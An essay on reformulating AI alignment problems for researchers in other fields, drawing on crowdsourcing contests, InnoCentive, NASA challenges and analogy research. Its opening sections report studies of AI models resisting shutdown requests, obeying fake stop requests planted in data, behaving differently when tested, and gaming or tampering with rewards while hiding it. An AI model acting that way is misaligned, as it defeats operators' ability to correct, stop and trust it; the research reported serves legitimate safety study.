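# Reformulating AI alignment problems so that researchers from other fields can work on them

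## Why alignment problems are hard for outsiders to pick up

AI alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, but researchers define this aim differently. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends to pursue. In *AI alignment topics*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano goes further and aims for systems that "robustly advance human interests". *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) says more loosely that a system should try to do the right thing by human standards. These definitions can classify the same system differently. A system that faithfully helped a company deceive its customers would be aligned to the company under the first definition, but Christiano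 would presumably not call it aligned at all.

These definitions give a mathematician or an economist nothing to prove or calculate yet, because none of them specifies what counts as an intention or an interest. The field would still like help from such people. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, estimated in its 2025 research agenda that ten times as many theorists could work on alignment using only the problems already known. Even AI researchers who already care about catastrophic risk often cannot tell what work they could do today that developers would find useful later, according to *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a post by researchers at the AI company Anthropic.

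### Four worries

A good part of alignment research goes back to a handful of worries, and four of them matter most here.

One alignment problem is that a system might resist when its operators try to switch it off. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) sets out the usual argument, which he considers incomplete: a system will usually achieve more of its goal by staying on, so a wide range of goals would give it a reason to avoid shutdown. Anthropic forbids its models to resist shutdown, and Microsoft AI included the same ban in a draft code of conduct in September 2026 (*Who Can Say No?*, 2026). In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured how current models behave. They inserted stop requests into recorded sessions of software work, ran 63,000 tests on seven models, and gave each model a way to check that the request came from its operator. The models failed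 to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 1.4% on sessions recorded from real developers, and 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks. Without the check, the highest rate for any model on the command-line tasks rose from 11.7% to 47.5%. Some of these failures may come from confusion about the instruction. Thorstad describes an earlier experiment in which three leading models kept working in 88% to 95% of trials, and a follow-up by another team in which the effect vanished once the researchers told the models exactly how to shut down.

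Supervision is a separate difficulty, because people train AI systems partly by judging what the systems produce, and this works only while the judges can tell good work from bad. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* describes the hard cases as tasks where expertise, cost or time limits human evaluation. Examples would be checking a proof in a narrow specialism or reviewing the security of a million lines of code. Researchers call work on this problem scalable oversight. They also have to allow for judges who make consistent errors on certain topics, since a system trained on their verdicts can learn to exploit those errors. Experiments are awkward to design because researchers can only score an oversight method on tasks whose answers somebody knows. UK AISI warns in its agenda that alignment methods may work unusually well on tasks that people can easily oversee, which would hide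 the methods' failures.

Some harmful behaviour is also too rare for testing to catch. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million tasks. A developer who tests it on ten thousand tasks has about a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but if customers then give it ten million tasks, it will do the dangerous thing about ten times. The rate also changes with the setting, which makes the problem worse. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, the model Qwen 3.8 27B ignored stop requests 0.9% of the time on programming tasks and 11.7% of the time on command-line tasks, so a tester who used only the programming tasks would have greatly underestimated the rate. Some models also recognise tests and behave differently in them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from "Hacker-Opus", a model that researchers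 had deliberately trained to be misaligned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on AI risk, concludes more generally that tests before release often fail to predict behaviour in the real world.

The last worry concerns rewards in reinforcement learning, where a developer trains a system by giving it a numerical reward for what it does, and the system learns whatever raises the number. The number only stands in for what the developer wants, so a coding agent rewarded for passing tests could learn to tamper with the tests. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists this kind of exploitation beside a subtler one, in which a system holds back an ability during training so that training does not change it. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for reward exploitation in models up to mid-2025 as only "weakly plausible". Two studies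 agreed that it happens, and one result was that simple gaming of a task can grow into direct tampering with the reward, but the rates were low and the settings artificial. *Who Can Say No?* reports newer evidence that, between May and July 2026, agents in internal training and evaluations at OpenAI cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

### Simon's distinction

None of these worries is obscure. A newcomer can understand each in a few minutes and still have no idea how to begin work on it. Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, gives the best account of why. Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wanted to know which problems a computer program could take on, and he collected six marks of a well-structured problem:

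1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between. Simon calls such a representation a problem space.
3. The solver can represent the moves that lead from one state to another.
4. Whatever the solver may learn about the problem fits into the same representation.
5. If the solution acts on the outside world, the representation reflects with complete accuracy how the world will respond.
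6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computing and searching.

Problems range from well structured to ill structured, depending on how fully they have these marks. Puzzles, in which a few rules fix every legal move, are near the well-structured end. Simon puts designing a house from scratch near the other end. The architect starts with no definite criterion for a good design, and nobody could list in advance all the materials and forms that might come up (Simon mentions ice and camel's hides). Drawings also predict the finished building imperfectly, and Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked.

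Simon argued that no sharp boundary separates well-structured from ill-structured problems, and that where a problem falls depends partly on who is solving it. In chess, for example, the best move is well defined in principle, but no program can compute it. A program maximises an approximate score instead, and the move with the highest score may still lose the game. Simon also suggested that problems are hardly ever well structured when people first meet them. Someone has to prepare them for a solver, and much of the effort of problem solving goes into that preparation. Stephen Reed's *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited* (2016) reviews four decades of later research and supports Simon's claim that the same principles of problem solving apply across the whole range, though they apply differently as problems become less structured.

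If Simon is right, alignment problems differ from other problems only in degree, so it makes sense to ask how far each of the four worries is from being well structured.

Shutdown seems the closest to a well-structured problem, at least for a single request. In the test by Biyani and colleagues, a recorded session fixes the starting point, the model can stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a signature check, and stopping counts as success. Simon described chess and architecture as well structured in the small and ill structured in the large, and the same is true of shutdown, since a test of one request doesn't cover an agent that weakens its operators' controls over several months. Even for a single request, the success criterion needs care. When Biyani and colleagues hid stop requests in data files that the models were reading, stopping counted as failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which obeyed genuine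 requests more reliably than most models, also stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes.

Oversight is closer to Simon's chess program. Whether a proof is valid or code has a security hole is a question with a definite answer, but finding it takes too much work, so the supervisor relies on an approximate judgement and the system learns to satisfy that judgement. Rare harm is more like the architect's problem. People can often recognise a harmful act when they see one, but they don't have a list of the situations the system will face or a test environment that responds as the world would.

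Reward design is probably the hardest alignment problem for outsiders to pick up, because the goal itself has not been defined. A reward function is someone's attempt to write down a goal for a machine to pursue, and that attempt may go wrong without anyone noticing. Someone who reformulates an alignment problem for researchers in another field may also misstate it without anyone noticing.

### From source problem to problem statement

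The source problem is the original worry. The problem statement is the rewritten version that the solver receives, consisting of the text, the assumptions and the test of success.

Thorstad's paper contains two formulations that are useful to compare. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues asked for a system that tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures such as a broken shutdown button, and preserves their ability to correct it as it evolves. In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley asked for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

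A decision theorist can start on Thornley's version right away. The button is either pressed or not, each of the agent's actions changes the chance that it is pressed, and the theorist can ask which preferences would lead the agent to leave it alone. But this version omits most of the 2015 list. An agent could meet all three of Thornley's conditions and still lie to its programmers about anything that has no bearing on the button, resist having its goals edited, or fail to repair a button that breaks by accident. The translation loss is whatever mattered in the source problem but is missing from the problem statement.

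Reformulating a problem also involves debatable choices, and a researcher who sees only one version may not notice them. Thornley and Thorstad, for example, restate the same source problem differently. Thorstad replaces the button with any request to shut down and requires shutdown only in specified circumstances. He also drops the rule against causing a shutdown, because he sees no reason to assume that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe should avoid encouraging its own shutdown. An agent that presses its own button therefore fails Thornley's version but may pass Thorstad's.

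### Teaching the person or rewriting the problem

Outsiders can help with alignment if someone teaches them the field or rewrites the problem for them. Teaching is the familiar approach, and courses and fellowships exist for it. For example, in a one-week project for the training organisation BlueDot, a participant set out to replicate a published experiment on shutdown resistance. Someone who has learned the original problem can notice when a neat result doesn't address it. But learning the field takes months, and an established complexity theorist has little reason to spend that long on it.

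Rewriting an alignment problem for another field shifts the work of translation to the person who states the problem, so researchers in that field can use the tools they already have. The alignment team at UK AISI takes this approach. It sketches the argument a developer would need to show that a system is safe, looks for gaps, tries to phrase each one as a well-defined problem in an existing discipline, and then funds people from that discipline who do not currently work on alignment. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* groups the questions by discipline and advises readers to skip to their own. Phrasing problems this way takes considerable preparation, and the team concedes in its 2025 agenda that many of the open problems it lists are not yet concrete enough to work on.

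Christiano hoped his list would attract, among others, researchers with unusual backgrounds, but many of its questions are in this half-prepared state. One is what properties a principal must have to ensure good outcomes if an agent is maximising the principal's evaluation of its performance. An economist will recognise the principal-agent problem, in which one party relies on another whose conduct it cannot fully observe, but will also see that "good outcomes" is undefined, so nobody could tell whether a proposed answer was right.

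Once a problem statement can stand on its own, its author can publish it and let people decide for themselves whether to work on it. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) calls this broadcast search and gives the British Parliament's 1714 prize for finding longitude at sea as a historical example. Parliament had an economic and strategic problem, which it restated as the need for a reliable method accurate to within a stated fraction of a degree, and it offered up to £20,000 for one. John Harrison, an unknown carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem with a clock, although Isaac Newton, who advised the judges, had been sure that only astronomy could provide the answer. People from distant fields often win modern contests too, but Jeppesen and Lakhani regard a clear problem statement and a criterion for solutions as indispensable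 to broadcast search.

Some seekers don't set a criterion for success in advance. *Integrative Solutions in Online Crowdsourcing Innovation Challenges* (Zaggl, Sun and colleagues, 2021) examines 21 contests in which companies and public agencies put broad strategic questions to a crowd and judged the answers for usefulness and novelty. This can work when the seeker can recognise a good answer, as a toy company can with an idea for future products. An AI developer would find it much harder to judge a proposed method for supervising systems more capable than its own staff, so it has to decide beforehand what would count as success.

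## How a problem statement is written for unknown solvers

A seeker that has decided what would count as success still has to explain the problem to people it has never met. Companies have long done this on InnoCentive, a website that the drug company Eli Lilly spun out in 2001. They post a research problem with a cash prize, and anyone who registers may try to solve it. Jeppesen and Lakhani obtained the site's records for 166 problems from the laboratories of 26 firms. In most cases the firm's own scientists had already tried and failed, sometimes for several years.

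### From the laboratory to the published statement

The firm's scientists wrote each problem statement with InnoCentive's staff, who helped them make it accessible to people from many fields and choose the size of the prize. The finished statement was two to three pages long and explained the problem, the judging criteria, the deadline, the prize and the disciplines to which the problem belonged. More than half of the problems required a tested result, such as an enzyme stabiliser that works at high pH. For the rest, a written proposal was enough. Solvers didn't know how many others were competing, and the firm judged the entries without knowing who had sent them.

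The site had up to 80,000 registered users, of whom 14,659 opened at least one full statement and 993 submitted a solution. The firms accepted solutions to 49 of the 166 problems, or about 30%. It is hard to say whether that is a good result, because Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues (2007), in *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving*, an earlier analysis of the same contests, report having no figure for how often laboratories solve comparable problems on their own. Jeppesen and Lakhani suspect that the problem statements caused some of the failures. A firm may have separated its problem from a larger one without noticing how the two interacted, or conceived of the problem in a way that made it unsolvable.

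The site's records show little about how statements were written, because most of that work happened inside the firms. *A Problem in the Making* (Wallin, Sieg and von Krogh, 2018) studies this work in seven companies and includes cases where it failed. In its account, a firm has to turn its internal difficulty into a problem that outsiders can work on, and the paper examines what this requires of the organisation.

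Vrolijk (2022), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Solving Complex Problems Through Innovation Contests*, followed the office that runs NASA's Centennial Challenges, a series of public prize contests for difficult engineering problems. Preparing a contest took the office and NASA's technical experts months. For a contest on turning carbon dioxide into glucose, they had to decide how pure the product should be, how large a system to allow and whether to exclude biological methods.

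Vrolijk identified 33 decisions of this kind and sorted them by how much freedom they left the solver. NASA could impose a limit, for example by ruling out any system above a certain weight. It could offer an incentive, such as extra points for a lighter system. Or it could leave the matter open and deal with whatever solutions arrived, which Vrolijk calls subsuming the variation. The experts tended to be stricter the more they knew about which solutions would work, but they could leave solvers free only when they knew the most.

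A strict limit on solutions is risky when the seeker knows little about which ones would work, because it may exclude the best design and is hard to change once people have started work. Alignment researchers are often in this position. If they prescribe the method as well as the test of success, they rely on knowledge they may not have.

### Why a stranger might succeed

Jeppesen and Lakhani explain outsiders' success by how people usually solve problems. Most start from methods that have worked for them before and look for an answer nearby, which researchers call local search. If the answer lies elsewhere, more effort from the same specialists may not find it. Someone from another field represents the problem differently and searches with different rules of thumb.

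Jeppesen and Lakhani borrow an illustration from the social scientist Scott Page. A rectangle is easy to describe with horizontal and vertical coordinates but awkward with angles and distances from a centre, and the reverse is true for a circle. Someone who knows only one system will think one of the shapes is difficult, although the difficulty comes from the system.

One InnoCentive case follows this pattern closely. A drug-research team had seen an abnormality in a study and didn't understand what it meant for the drug's safety. Toxicologists inside and outside the firm could not explain it either. After the firm published the problem, a protein crystallographer solved it within weeks using methods common in her field.

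To find out whether such cases were typical, Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed the people who had submitted solutions. Each solver rated a problem from 1 (inside their field of expertise) to 7 (outside it), with 4 as the boundary. After correcting for solvers' choice of which problems to attempt, the researchers estimated that each step up the scale raised the odds of winning by 3.3%, or by about a fifth from 1 to 7.

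The link between winning and a solver's distance from the problem's field is small and based on little data. Jeppesen and Lakhani used their sample of more than 12,000 scientists to model who submits a solution, but they estimated the effect of distance from 320 survey replies, only 39 of them from winners. The simple correlation between distance and winning was 0.09, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out people who had worked in teams. The average distance rating was only 2.9, so most solvers thought they were working inside their field or close to it. People who found a problem completely foreign probably never entered, and Jeppesen and Lakhani expect that the advantage would become a disadvantage at great distances. The effect for women was larger, as they were 23.4% more likely to win. Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that women's exclusion from the core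 of many sciences gives them a different perspective, or that women enter only when they are confident, but only seven of the winners in the survey were women.

The winners were usually experts in some field. People who listed fewer scientific interests were more likely to win, and 72.5% of winners based their entries at least partly on existing solutions, their own or someone else's. For alignment, this is a reason to look for established specialists in neighbouring disciplines rather than bright generalists.

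A seeker can't know in advance which specialist has the right method, so it helps to reach many kinds. Lakhani and colleagues found that, across problems, the range of scientific interests among those who submitted solutions was the strongest predictor of success. A one-standard-deviation increase in that range raised the probability of a solution by 39%. The number of submissions had no significant effect once they took the range into account. The four winners of one food-grade polymer problem, who included an aerospace physicist and the owner of a small agricultural business, each used a different mechanism.

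### When solvers change the problem

An outsider may also solve a somewhat different problem from the one in the statement. Vrolijk gives the example of NASA's contest for a more flexible astronaut glove. NASA's statement emphasised the pressure difference between the inside of the spacesuit and the vacuum outside. Peter Homer, an unemployed engineer, decided that the problem was how to constrain something while allowing it to move. That made his experience of sewing boat sails relevant, and he designed a pattern of wrapped fabric that let the glove bend at the knuckles. He won the contest both times NASA held it.

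Vrolijk studied this kind of reformulation more systematically at a public forum that NASA held in 2014. NASA was choosing between a mission to capture a small asteroid whole and one to pick a boulder off a larger asteroid. In each of two cities, it briefed about 90 volunteers with no space industry experience on the costs and risks, then asked for their views. From recordings of the discussions at seven tables, Vrolijk extracted 438 distinct answers.

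About two-thirds of the answers addressed a question that the participants had framed themselves. At one table, for example, the facilitator brought up public excitement about the mission. The participants compared choosing a mission to buying a house, where a stable building and good schools matter more than a nice colour, and concluded that excitement was a poor reason for the choice.

Vrolijk found that when participants kept to NASA's question and the information in the briefing, 40% of their answers were useful. When they brought in their own question, their own knowledge or both, between 56% and 58% were. Participants who changed the question were also more likely to explain their reasoning, which seems to be why their answers did better. Once Vrolijk took explanations into account, changing the question no longer had a significant effect.

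The forum was not a contest, and paid online workers, not NASA, rated the answers, using criteria that Vrolijk had drawn from interviews with the agency's staff. The task also suited reformulation unusually well, because NASA wanted to know what people thought of two options, and a new way of looking at the choice was useful in itself. By contrast, someone who asks for a proof may gain nothing from a proof of a different statement.

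Still, the result about explanations suggests that a seeker in alignment could ask solvers to describe any change they made to the problem and why they think their version still matters. Otherwise an expert may reject a good idea because it doesn't look like an answer to the question, or accept a neat answer without noticing that it answers a different question.

### How much to specify

A more detailed statement gives solvers more information about what the seeker wants, but takes more work to read and satisfy. Jiang, Huang and Beil (2018), in *The Role of Problem Specification in Crowdsourcing Contests for Design Problems*, modelled this trade-off for logo design contests. They distinguish conceptual objectives, which describe what the design should achieve, such as conveying reliability, from execution guidelines, which give instructions about details such as colours and shapes.

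Suppose the statement lists S objectives. A designer tries to satisfy r of them and then submits m drafts. Her expected cost is

c₁S + c₂(1/p)^r + c₃m

The term c₁S is the effort of understanding the objectives, including those the designer decides to ignore. In the middle term, p is the chance that any one idea satisfies a given objective, so she needs (1/p)^r ideas on average to find one that satisfies all r objectives. If p is one half, three objectives take eight ideas and six take 64. The last term is the effort of making drafts. The effort per draft, c₃, falls when the seeker provides more guidelines, because the designer has fewer details to work out.

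Designers enter the contest if they expect it to be worthwhile. Adding objectives raises the cost of taking part, so fewer designers enter. In equilibrium each designer submits A(N−1)/(N²c₃) drafts, where A is the prize, N is the number of designers who enter, and c₃ is the cost of a draft. If guidelines halve that cost, each designer makes twice as many drafts and spends the same amount in total, so guidelines produce more drafts without changing the number of entrants. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a seeker should provide every guideline it has but only a few objectives. In their simulations, the best number of objectives was between two and five.

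They tested the model on 463 seven-day logo contests, each with a $200 prize. A contest attracted 26 designers on average, and each additional objective was associated with about 0.5 fewer designers. Statements with more guidelines received more drafts from each designer but did not attract more designers. This is what the model predicts, although seekers who write long lists may differ from other seekers in other ways.

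A change to the website in 2017 provided a better test. The platform added a short example to the box for objectives and replaced the open question about style with multiple-choice questions. The average number of objectives fell from 5.7 to 3.8. After adjusting for the existing trend and contest length, Jiang and colleagues found that contests attracted about ten more designers than before. But each designer submitted almost one fewer draft. Jiang and colleagues think the multiple-choice questions prevented some seekers from giving the detailed guidance they used to give. The drop in drafts was clearest in comparison with earlier contests that had long answers about style.

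Ye and Koh (2023), in *Problem Specification in Crowdsourcing Contests*, also studied a platform that replaced open-ended logo briefs with structured ones. They found that contests then tended to attract fewer solvers and produce lower-quality ideas. More seekers posted contests after the change, so the same designers may have been divided among more contests, but that would not necessarily explain the lower quality. The disagreement matters because Jiang and colleagues counted designers and drafts, so their advice on getting the best design depends on the model being right about quality.

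The wording of a problem statement can greatly affect how many people respond, even when the problem stays the same. In *On the "right" problem formulation*, Ehls, Fretschner and colleagues gave members of an online community for sound products different versions of a request for ideas on making headphones more comfortable. The best version drew almost twice as many submissions as the worst. Adding information about a solution's requirements seemed to help, and so did involving the community in judging the ideas. The researchers measured how many people responded, and more ideas need not include a better one.

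These studies of detail deal with logos and consumer products, and their advice on objectives may be harmful in science. A logo that conveys reliability but not warmth is still usable, so leaving out an objective only slightly lowers the quality of what the seeker gets. The conditions of a scientific problem often depend on each other. Thornley's shutdown problem, for example, requires that the agent not try to prevent people from pressing the shutdown button. Dropping that condition would shorten the problem and perhaps attract more decision theorists, but an agent that kept everyone away from the button could then count as a solution.

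Jiang and colleagues contrast their model with one by Erat and Krishnan (2012), which is closer to the scientific case. It assumes that the problem is well defined and that solvers choose from a set of known approaches. A seeker may do better by leaving the problem statement incomplete, because solvers who are less sure which approach will succeed try more approaches between them. Someone posing an alignment problem could combine this with Vrolijk's findings by stating the test of success in full and saying little about which approach looks promising. Neither study tested that combination.

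### Getting distant solvers to look

Jeppesen and Lakhani's finding about distance applies only to people who submitted a solution. In their data, a person who opened a problem statement was more likely to submit a solution if the problem matched the scientific interests in their profile. Distant solvers may therefore have an advantage when they submit but be less likely to do so.

Ihl, Kleer and Reerink, in *Distance Dilemma in Innovation Crowdsourcing*, studied how scientists respond to nanoscience and nanotechnology problems at different distances from their own work. They measured this distance by statistically analyzing the topics in more than 900,000 scientific papers, instead of relying on the scientists' own ratings. They then randomly assigned problems to scientists and asked whether they would submit a solution under various contract terms. The scientists paid less attention to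 distant problems, and to take part in those, they wanted a larger prize and the right to license their invention to others as well. Scientists close to a problem cared more about terms that protected the knowledge they already had.

These answers concern hypothetical contracts, but they come from working scientists and real requests for proposals, so they bear more directly on alignment than the logo contests do. They suggest that an alignment organisation can't expect mathematicians or economists to come across its problems, however clearly it states them. It may have to publish where those people already look and pay them more than it would pay somebody already working on alignment. A right to license an invention would mean little to someone who proves a theorem. The right to publish the theorem under their own name might serve the same purpose, though Ihl and colleagues did not test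 that.

### Solutions that arrive without a problem

All of this research assumes that somebody formulates a problem before somebody else solves it. Eric von Hippel and Georg von Krogh dispute this in *Identifying Viable "Need–Solution Pairs"* (2016), arguing that in everyday life people often discover a need and a solution together. Someone sees a new tool, realises it would be useful and adopts it, without ever having thought they had the problem it solves. They formulate the problem afterwards, if at all.

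Von Hippel and von Krogh think that in some circumstances it can be better not to start with a problem. This avoids the work of formulating one, which for NASA took experts months, and the restrictions that any formulation places on the possible answers. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't claim that it applies to every kind of problem.

The InnoCentive contests partly fit their argument. Most winners already had something to build on before they saw the problem statement, so the statement often let people with a solution know that somebody needed it. The statement was still necessary, since the crystallographer would not otherwise have heard about the toxicology problem.

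Alignment researchers could look for such pairs without publishing any problem, for example by attending conferences in other fields and listening for useful results. But someone has to recognise the match. People can try a new tool to see whether it helps, whereas a researcher who finds a promising theorem about, say, auditing has to work out whether its assumptions hold for an AI system. That requires much of the same work as writing a problem statement, although only for results that already exist.

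## Abstraction: restating a problem without its field's vocabulary

People from other fields often can't recognise that they know how to solve a problem until its author removes the words and details specific to its home field. Kittur, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling up analogical innovation with crowds and AI*, define this process, called abstraction, as representing a problem without its surface features, in a way that makes it easier to compare with other problems. They call this representation a schema. For example, the schema for a device that pulls leaves off a rake is something that detaches things using a comb.

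An abstract version of a problem should be as hard as the original but understandable without knowledge of the original field. Simplification, by contrast, drops what is difficult about the problem, so people may solve the simpler version without getting closer to solving the original. Popularisation explains the problem to lay readers, who may then understand why it matters but still can't work on it.

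### The antibody contest

Karim Lakhani, who co-wrote the InnoCentive studies, later helped run a contest that depended on abstraction. *Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems* (Lakhani, Boudreau and colleagues, 2013), a letter to *Nature Biotechnology*, describes the contest.

The problem came from immunology. Most genes exist as single units, but each immune cell assembles its own antibody genes from shorter segments. For the part of the antibody called the heavy chain, a cell combines one segment from each of three sets, V, D and J. It may add or delete DNA letters where the segments join, and mutations then change other letters. Humans have fewer than 100 heavy-chain segments, but this process can produce around 10³⁰ different molecules. To interpret an antibody gene, an immunologist first has to work out which segments it came from. This is difficult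 because the segments are often short, there are many changes, and a typical laboratory run produces about 100,000 sequences.

The organisers restated the task for programmers. The solver receives 100,000 strings of letters, each made by joining three shorter strings, one from each of the known sets A, B and C. Letters have been inserted or deleted at the joins, and other letters have been substituted. The solver has to write a program that finds the three original strings in each case.

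The organisers left out the biology but kept everything that made the task hard, including the substitutions and the changes at the joins. Without those details, a program could have looked for exact matches, but it would have failed on real antibody genes. A popular account that compared the immune system to someone shuffling cards would have given a programmer nothing to program. The organisers also didn't require the methods that biologists preferred, so solvers could try their own.

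To make test data, the organisers then generated artificial sequences from all the known heavy-chain segments, using the rates of insertion, deletion and mutation observed in real antibodies. One set was public, for practice. A private set gave contestants a running score during the contest, and another private set decided the final ranking, so that nobody could win by fitting a program to data they had already seen. The organisers warn that this stage needs great care, because contestants examine test data closely and will probably exploit any accidental pattern that raises their score.

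The prizes depended only on a score that combined accuracy and speed, and the organisers told the contestants how they calculated it. They wanted a program that was roughly as accurate as existing tools, or better, and could process 100,000 sequences in 30 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer.

The contest ran for two weeks on TopCoder, an online community of more than 400,000 programmers, and offered $6,000 in prizes. It attracted 733 people, and 122 of them, from 69 countries, submitted a total of 654 programs. Nearly half of those 122 were professionals and the rest were students. None was a computational biologist, and only five said they worked in research and development or the life sciences.

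The organisers compared each contestant's final program with MegaBLAST, a general-purpose program from the US National Institutes of Health, and with idAb, software that Ramy Arnaout, one of the organisers, had written for this task.

| Program | Accuracy on 100,000 sequences | Time for 1 million sequences |
|---|---|---|
| MegaBLAST | 72% | 15,623 seconds |
| idAb | 77% | 2,845 seconds |
| Best contest entries | 80% (eight entries) | 16 seconds (three entries) |

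Thirty entries were more accurate than MegaBLAST, and 16 of those also beat idAb. Entries at least as accurate as the existing tools took 89 seconds on average to process a million sequences, though the most accurate entries were not necessarily the fastest. Accuracy could not improve much further, because some sequences lose their D segment or change so much that no program could identify the original.

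The contest therefore improved speed far more than accuracy. Three computer scientists who reviewed the code found ten basic techniques in 89 combinations, and programs that combined more of them tended to score higher. MegaBLAST used four of the ten, and idAb used three. Several of the techniques were general programming methods, such as using processor instructions that compare up to 16 letters at once. Once the problem was stated in terms of strings, a skilled programmer could apply these methods, which an immunologist might never have learned.

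Lakhani, Boudreau and colleagues conclude that prize contests are a robust and reliable way to get solutions. This is a strong conclusion to draw from one contest on a problem that suited programmers so well, and one of the organisers worked for TopCoder. The contest was cheap partly because most of the work was unpaid. In *Unique collaboration shows that hurdles in basic science can be solved outside* (2013), a Harvard Medical School press release, Lakhani says that a laboratory would normally hire a postdoctoral researcher for such a task, which could take well over a year. The contestants reported 2,684 hours of work, also more than a year for one full-time employee, and the prizes came to a little over $2 an hour.

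### Why abstract descriptions help

Psychologists studied the difficulty that abstraction is meant to overcome long before online contests existed. The best-known experiments use a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

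Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a story to read before they tried this puzzle. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress, but a large force would set off mines on the roads leading to it. He sends small groups along many roads at once, and they meet at the fortress. About one in ten students solved the puzzle without the story, and about three in ten solved it after reading the story. When the experimenters also hinted that the story might help, about three-quarters solved it. Many students therefore had what they needed but didn't notice that it was relevant.

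In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak looked for ways to help students notice that a story they had read could help them solve a puzzle. Adding a diagram or a statement of the underlying principle to a single story made little difference. Students did much better when they read two different stories and described what the stories had in common. Those who described the shared structure well were the most likely to solve the puzzle.

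An outside solver may be in the same position as these students. An economist might know a method from auction theory that would help with an alignment problem, but miss the connection because the problem is described in terms of software agents. A good abstract statement of the problem makes the shared structure easier to see, much like the experimenters' hint.

Lixiu Yu, Aniket Kittur and Robert Kraut turned this idea into a procedure for large groups of online workers. One group wrote the schema, another used it to look for similar ideas in other fields, and a third applied those ideas to the original problem. The second group never saw the original problem, so its details could not limit where they looked. Judges rated the resulting ideas as significantly more novel and useful than those from brainstorming or from concrete examples. Kittur and colleagues review this work together with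 later studies.

In another experiment, workers searched a website of product ideas for ones that might help with a problem. Some were given the schema, some a list of the problem's concrete features, and others the original description. Those with the schema found significantly more ideas that matched the problem's underlying structure. Other participants then saw a sample of what each group had found, and the schema group's sample led to the most creative solutions.

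Abstract descriptions also changed which experts people thought of asking. The researchers wanted a power strip that could hold more plugs, and asked workers which kinds of expert might have useful ideas. Workers who read the original description suggested electricians and computer technicians, while those who read only that someone needed to fit objects of different sizes into a container suggested carpenters and contortionists. A search of carpenters' ideas turned up curved drawers, which led to a design with the plugs along a curve. An alignment organisation could decide where to publish a problem in the same way, by showing the abstract version to people from many fields and asking who would know how to solve it.

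Kittur and colleagues give sizes for only two of the effects in their review, and in both a computer did the searching. In one, researchers trained a neural network to represent a product's purpose separately from its mechanism. Participants then had to redesign a phone case that also charges the phone. Some saw products with a similar purpose but a different mechanism, while others saw the results of an ordinary text search or a random selection. Judges who didn't know which group an idea came from rated about twice as many of the first group's ideas as good. *Accelerating Innovation Through Analogy Mining* (2017) is the original report. In the other, a mechanical engineer who had spent months looking for ideas in other fields received papers from a similar system and from a standard one. The new system found twice as many papers that the engineer considered valuable and unexplored, but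 this was a case study of one person.

These studies are good evidence that abstract descriptions help people find ideas they would otherwise miss, but much weaker evidence that people outside the field can complete the solution. Most of the studies concerned household products, and judges rated ideas that nobody had built. Kittur and colleagues suspect that adapting an idea to a complex research problem requires deep knowledge of the field, but they did not test how much expertise each stage needs. The antibody contest didn't need this adaptation, because a program that found the right strings already solved the biologists' task, but a theorem about alignment would still need adapting.

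### How much to leave out

Removing too many details from a problem can make it too general to lead people to relevant ideas. Kittur and colleagues tested how much to remove, using the design of a kindergarten chair. Workers first turned the task into a list of requirements, such as being easy to move and not pinching fingers. The researchers then varied how abstractly they described those requirements. "Safety" was too general. "Prevent tipping over" led people to more relevant ideas, which still came from distant fields, such as toys that right themselves when pushed, and the resulting chairs were significantly better. The best combination was an abstract description of the setting with concrete requirements.

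This result makes sense because a more general description matches more things, but a smaller share of them will help. Someone could describe the antibody problem as working out which parts a damaged object was made from. An archaeologist might recognise that description, but methods for reassembling pots would probably not help with 100,000 strings. Chan and Schunn (2015) also note that studies have reached different conclusions about whether ideas from distant fields lead to the most creative solutions, and in Chan, Schunn and Dow's *Overreliance on conceptually far sources decreases the creativity of ideas*, people who relied too heavily on such ideas did worse.

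A seeker should keep a detail if a correct solution would have to take it into account. In the antibody problem, the mutations should stay because a program that ignored them would give wrong answers. The seeker can leave out that the strings came from immune cells, because the program would be the same if they came from anywhere else.

A restatement can leave out the purpose behind a problem. When Kittur and colleagues extended their system to research papers, they separated each paper's specific question from its larger goals. The system found more of the known analogies between papers when it ignored the larger goals. A paper on AI safety may address nearly the same statistical question as one on bridge inspection, yet have no methods in common with another AI safety paper. An alignment researcher could therefore put the specific question first and explain the larger goal separately, for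 solvers who want to know why the question matters.

### One worry at three levels

How abstractly a problem is stated affects who can help solve it. For example, one worry is that harmful behaviour may be too rare for testing to catch. A very specific version of this problem would name a model, the software that runs it and the tasks in the test, and ask how often the model will ignore stop requests once customers use it. Only people who know those systems could start work on that question, and an answer might apply only to that model.

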